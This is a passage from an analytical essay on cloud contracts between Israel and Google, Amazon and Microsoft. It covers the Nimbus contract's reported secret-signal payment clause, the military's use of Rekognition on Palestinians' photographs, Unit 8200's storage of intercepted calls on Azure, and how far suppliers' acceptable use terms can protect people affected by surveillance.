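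Israel has a good reason for part of this, because a government that moves its tax, health and defence records onto foreign companies' computers needs to know that a boycott campaign cannot cut off its access, especially during a war. That is a reason to require long notice periods and protect essential services, but not to make a supplier keep serving a customer who uses a facial recognition tool in a way the supplier's policy prohibits.

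### A warning hidden in a payment

The strangest reported term deals with foreign investigators. American courts can order Google or Amazon to hand over data they store abroad, and can forbid them to tell the customer. The leaked documents describe a way around such an order, which the contract calls "special compensation". It works as follows, according to the Guardian and TRANSCEND Media Service's *‘No Restrictions’ and a Secret ‘Wink’*, a repost of +972's article:

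1. A foreign authority obtains Israeli data from one of the companies and forbids it to say so.
2. The company pays the Israeli government a four-digit sum in shekels within 24 hours.
3. The sum is the country's telephone code followed by zeros, so 1,000 shekels stands for the United States (+1) and 3,900 for Italy (+39).
4. If even that would break the secrecy order, the company pays 100,000 shekels, which reveals that some country has the data but not which.

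A prosecutor investigating a possible war crime might want the order kept secret so that nobody destroys evidence or warns a suspect, and the signal would defeat that purpose. Several legal experts told +972 that the arrangement was a clever way to obey the letter of the law but not its spirit. Israeli officials had themselves written that their demands "might collide" with US law and leave the companies to choose between breaking the contract and breaking the law (The Wire).

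Amazon replied that it has no processes for getting around its confidentiality obligations. Google said the idea that it would evade its legal duties was completely wrong, according to Misbar (2025). Neither company answered when reporters asked whether it had ever sent the signal. Israel's Finance Ministry said it was baseless to suggest that Israel makes companies break the law, but refused to discuss confidential terms. No payment of this kind has come to light, so the public evidence covers only what the companies agreed to.

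### Google's advice before it signed

Google had considered the risk to Palestinians before it signed the Nimbus contract. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that the company's lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants had warned that Israel could use the cloud services in human rights violations, including in the West Bank. The Intercept reported more of these discussions in May 2025, including that Google's staff expected to have little insight into what Israel did with the technology and little power to stop it. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy Google hired to examine the deal, recommended withholding machine learning and AI tools. Training materials published by The Intercept in 2022 show that Google offered Israel such tools anyway.

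Google's assessment was accurate about the main problem, the loss of control. It had no visible effect on the contract.

### Three and a half million photographs

The limits on Amazon became more important on 16 November 2026, when the Guardian published another set of leaked documents. In early 2024 an Israeli military department called Rolling Stone uploaded about 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to AWS to analyse them with Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service. IBTimes UK's *Israeli Military Uploaded 3.5 Million Photos of Palestinians to Amazon* reports that Rolling Stone's database also records people's families, property, work permits and checkpoint crossings.

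Amazon had already restricted police use of Rekognition, but the restriction did not protect Palestinians at army checkpoints. La Notizia's *Riconoscimento facciale a Gaza, la rivelazione del Guardian* reports that Amazon stopped police from using the service in June 2020 and extended the ban until further notice in May 2021, a month after Israel awarded Nimbus.

AWS says it has no "visibility" into what customers do on its cloud, but that answer is incomplete here because the department reportedly told Amazon in early 2024 that it wanted Rekognition for a facial recognition project. Biometric Update's *Amazon’s facial recognition safeguards face questions over Israeli military surveillance* compares the project with Amazon's own rules. Amazon's 2021 acceptable use policy already banned violations of other people's rights and let the company investigate suspected breaches and disable the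 resources involved. Amazon updated its more specific responsible AI rules in January 2025, after the upload. Biometric Update concludes that the reporting does not prove a breach of either policy. Even if Amazon found a breach, the Nimbus contract, as reported, would prevent it from suspending the service.

The documents also do not show what the army did with the results, what accuracy threshold it set, or whether a person checked the matches. They do not link Rekognition to any particular arrest. The threshold and human checks matter because the database is so large. At a hypothetical rate of one false match per million comparisons, a single search through 3.5 million photographs would return three or four wrong people on average.

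La Notizia recalls the case of the poet Mosab Abu Toha, whom Israeli soldiers detained at a checkpoint in Gaza in November 2023 after a wrong match. They held him for two days, beat and questioned him, and then told him it had been a mistake. The New York Times traced his case to software from the Israeli company Corsight and to Google Photos, a consumer product, not to Amazon.

### Intercepted calls on Azure

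Microsoft bid for the Nimbus contract and lost. Sources told the Guardian that its refusal of some Israeli demands had hurt its bid. The company kept a large business with the Ministry of Defense, which Microsoft (2025) describes as a standard commercial relationship, subject to the same terms as every other customer.

In May 2025, after employee protests and press reports, the company announced that its own reviewers and an outside firm had found no evidence that the ministry had broken those terms or used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents.

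On 6 August the Guardian, +972 and Local Call alleged that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, had since 2022 stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in a separate area of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The system reportedly took in millions of calls a day, which officers could replay and analyse. Intelligence sources said that officers had used the calls to prepare airstrikes in Gaza. According to leaked Microsoft documents summarised in The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief*, 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data were held in the Netherlands, although it is unclear how much of this belonged to Unit 8200.

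The Israeli military responded that Microsoft had not stored or processed data for it. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate and announced a decision on 25 September. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees that Microsoft had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had therefore disabled specified subscriptions.

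Smith described the cut-off as a step to ensure compliance with Microsoft's terms, which let the company act without formally accusing a government. News coverage often went further. The New Arab, for instance, wrote that Microsoft's review had determined that its products were helping to carry out mass surveillance of Palestinians, which Smith never stated as a finding.

### The term Microsoft relied on

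Smith based the decision on the principle that Microsoft does not "provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians", and said its standard terms prohibit such use. Neither of the two main documents contains the words "mass surveillance". In August 2026, the acceptable use policy for online services still banned illegal use and use that would "violate the rights of others". The code of conduct for AI services in force when the Guardian published was more explicit. It banned unlawful surveillance and, separately, the ongoing surveillance or persistent tracking of a person without their valid consent.

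The AI code therefore applied more clearly to any use of AI to transcribe or translate the calls than to the stored recordings. For the recordings, Microsoft had to interpret a general phrase about rights. The ministry could have argued that Israeli law allowed the interception and that no court had found a violation. Microsoft invited the ministry to show that its use complied with the terms. If the ministry tried, neither side has published the exchange, so outsiders don't know how well Microsoft's interpretation would hold up if challenged.

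None of this wording in Microsoft's terms mentions nationality, so "others" and "individual" cover someone in Hebron as fully as someone in Haifa or Seattle. The surveillance limits that Anthropic sought and OpenAI obtained in Washington, by contrast, were about Americans. A rule against mass surveillance of civilians still allows an agency to listen to a suspected militant or look for a hostage, which weakens the argument that a supplier cannot protect foreigners without refusing ordinary intelligence work. Microsoft gave Israel emergency help with hostage rescue after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023, approving some requests and refusing others.

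The AI code is broader than that principle. Read literally, its ban on surveillance without consent would stop police from using Microsoft's AI on any wiretap, since no suspect consents. Microsoft presumably does not enforce it that way. It can cut off customers at its "sole discretion", so the protection depends more on which breaches it decides to pursue than on the text. Smith wrote that Microsoft had applied the principle in every country for more than two decades. The company's unpublished May agreement with the US Defense Department would be a harder test of that claim, because US law permits so much surveillance of foreigners.

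Standard terms mainly protect the supplier, as another clause in Microsoft's acceptable use terms shows. If a failure of the service could kill or injure people, the customer uses it at its own risk and must cover Microsoft's costs if anyone sues, but the clause gives the injured person nothing.

### What Microsoft could not see

Neither Microsoft nor Covington looked at the recordings or the ministry's other files, because Microsoft's second principle was to respect customers' privacy. They worked from Microsoft's own records, such as accounts, emails and internal messages. These can show that a customer in Israel is storing a huge amount of data in the Netherlands and paying for AI services, but not that the data consists of civilians' phone calls.

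Microsoft had admitted in May that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not reach because of its privacy commitments, and he thanked the newspaper. The May review, which did not have the sources' information, had found nothing. Microsoft enforced its terms because people inside or close to the Israeli military talked to journalists, and suppliers cannot rely on such disclosures.

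Some Microsoft employees in Israel may have known more than headquarters did about how Unit 8200 used Azure. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that senior managers worried that staff there had not been fully open about it. Several people managing projects with the unit had served in it or were reservists. Sources said the inquiry had also examined conflicting loyalties among the Tel Aviv staff. Secret government work usually requires employees with security clearances, who are often nationals of the customer's country and may be forbidden to tell their own managers what they see.

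The inquiry ended in June 2026. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* left the September findings unchanged and announced five measures:

- a stricter review of national security work before the company signs a contract;
- a fresh look at how it handles employees' security clearances outside the United States;
- periodic checks on whether its policies still fit a customer's work when circumstances change;
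- more guidance for employees on acceptable use;
- a channel through which employees can report concerns, anonymously if they wish.

No Azure for Apartheid, a group that campaigns against Microsoft's Israeli contracts, called the investigation a sham (HG, 2026, *No Azure for Apartheid call out Microsoft ‘sham’ investigation*). "Sham" seems too strong, since the inquiry led Microsoft to cut off a military customer. But *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (The Decoder, 2026) is right that the investigation left the central facts unexamined, namely what was on the servers and how officers used it. The summary also omits that the head of Microsoft's Israeli business and several other managers had left. The pre-contract review is probably the most useful of the five measures, because it does not require Microsoft to see the customer's data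 later.

### What continued, and where the calls went

Microsoft disabled services for one unit but still sells software, Azure storage and AI services, including translation, to the Ministry of Defense, and helps protect Israel against cyberattacks. Straight Arrow News' *Microsoft cuts off Israeli surveillance use of its tech* reports that an Israeli official told CNN the cut-off had not damaged the military's capabilities. Officials would have reason to say this whether or not it was true, but the military did have time to prepare. It appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands soon after the August report, weeks before Microsoft acted.

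Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to put the calls on AWS. Amazon did not comment, and no later report has confirmed that the calls were moved there. The Insider's *Израильская армия загрузила в облако Amazon 3,5 млн фотографий палестинцев*, a Russian summary of the Guardian's report, reports that Rolling Stone moved large amounts of data to AWS in 2023, two years before the dispute with Microsoft. The army's photographs of Palestinians are therefore not evidence that it moved to Amazon because Microsoft enforced its terms.

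A report in the Israeli business newspaper Globes is better evidence of a shift. JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office’s defense ties* (May 2026) cites Globes as reporting that some defence systems had moved to Amazon and Google in recent months. The ministry was expected to renew its main Microsoft contracts later in the year, but on a smaller scale.

### Protection for people without a vote

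Microsoft's example partly supports the argument for strong supplier terms, because it shows that a company can act to protect people whom no legislature represents. Seven weeks after the Guardian's report, Microsoft had withdrawn services from one of the world's most capable intelligence agencies over its treatment of foreigners, without an order from any court or parliament. It kept the rest of its business with the ministry.

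It is much less clear that any Palestinian was better off. The system had been running for about three years by the time Microsoft acted. Microsoft did not stop the interception, which takes place on phone networks, and it could not make the unit delete the recordings. It did not notify the people recorded, whom it could not have identified without opening the files. Those people cannot enforce the terms or complain through the new reporting channel, which is for employees. They may have gained from some delay and expense for the unit, and perhaps from more caution among other customers, but no one has measured either effect.

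Other countries' laws could be firmer than supplier terms, since a company cannot waive them. EU data protection law applies regardless of nationality, and the data was in the Netherlands and Ireland. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked Ireland's data protection regulator to investigate Microsoft. But a customer can avoid that law too, by moving its data. Google develops part of its cloud technology in Switzerland. Swiss authorities examined its work for Israel and found that neither of the laws they considered covered it, according to Swissinfo. One member of parliament has proposed licensing or notification rules for cloud services to cover such work, but another objects that this would drive technology firms away.

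### How a customer avoids the terms

The opposing claim is that a determined customer will get a supplier's limits removed by contract or find another supplier. In 2021, Israel reportedly required companies to give up those limits to win a contract that several large companies wanted. If the Guardian's sources are right about Microsoft's bid, the tender also favored the companies most willing to give up control. Israel could then change suppliers in 2025 with little difficulty, because it already had a contract with two companies that had agreed not to cut it off.

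Israel's position was unusually strong, however, because it was offering a national contract worth over a billion dollars and at least two capable suppliers were willing to accept its conditions. A smaller state might have to accept the standard terms. Switching suppliers also takes longer for some services. A unit can copy audio files to another company's servers within weeks, but software that staff have built around one supplier's AI tools may take much longer to rebuild. A supplier's threat to withdraw is therefore stronger for those tools than for storage.

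Israel negotiated away the companies' right to suspend service, so its officials must have thought that Google or Amazon might use it. Microsoft was able to interrupt one surveillance project under its standard terms because Israel had not made it give them up. Amazon's policies contain the same rule, but it may not protect the people in Rolling Stone's photographs at all, who could easily be the people whose calls were on Azure.
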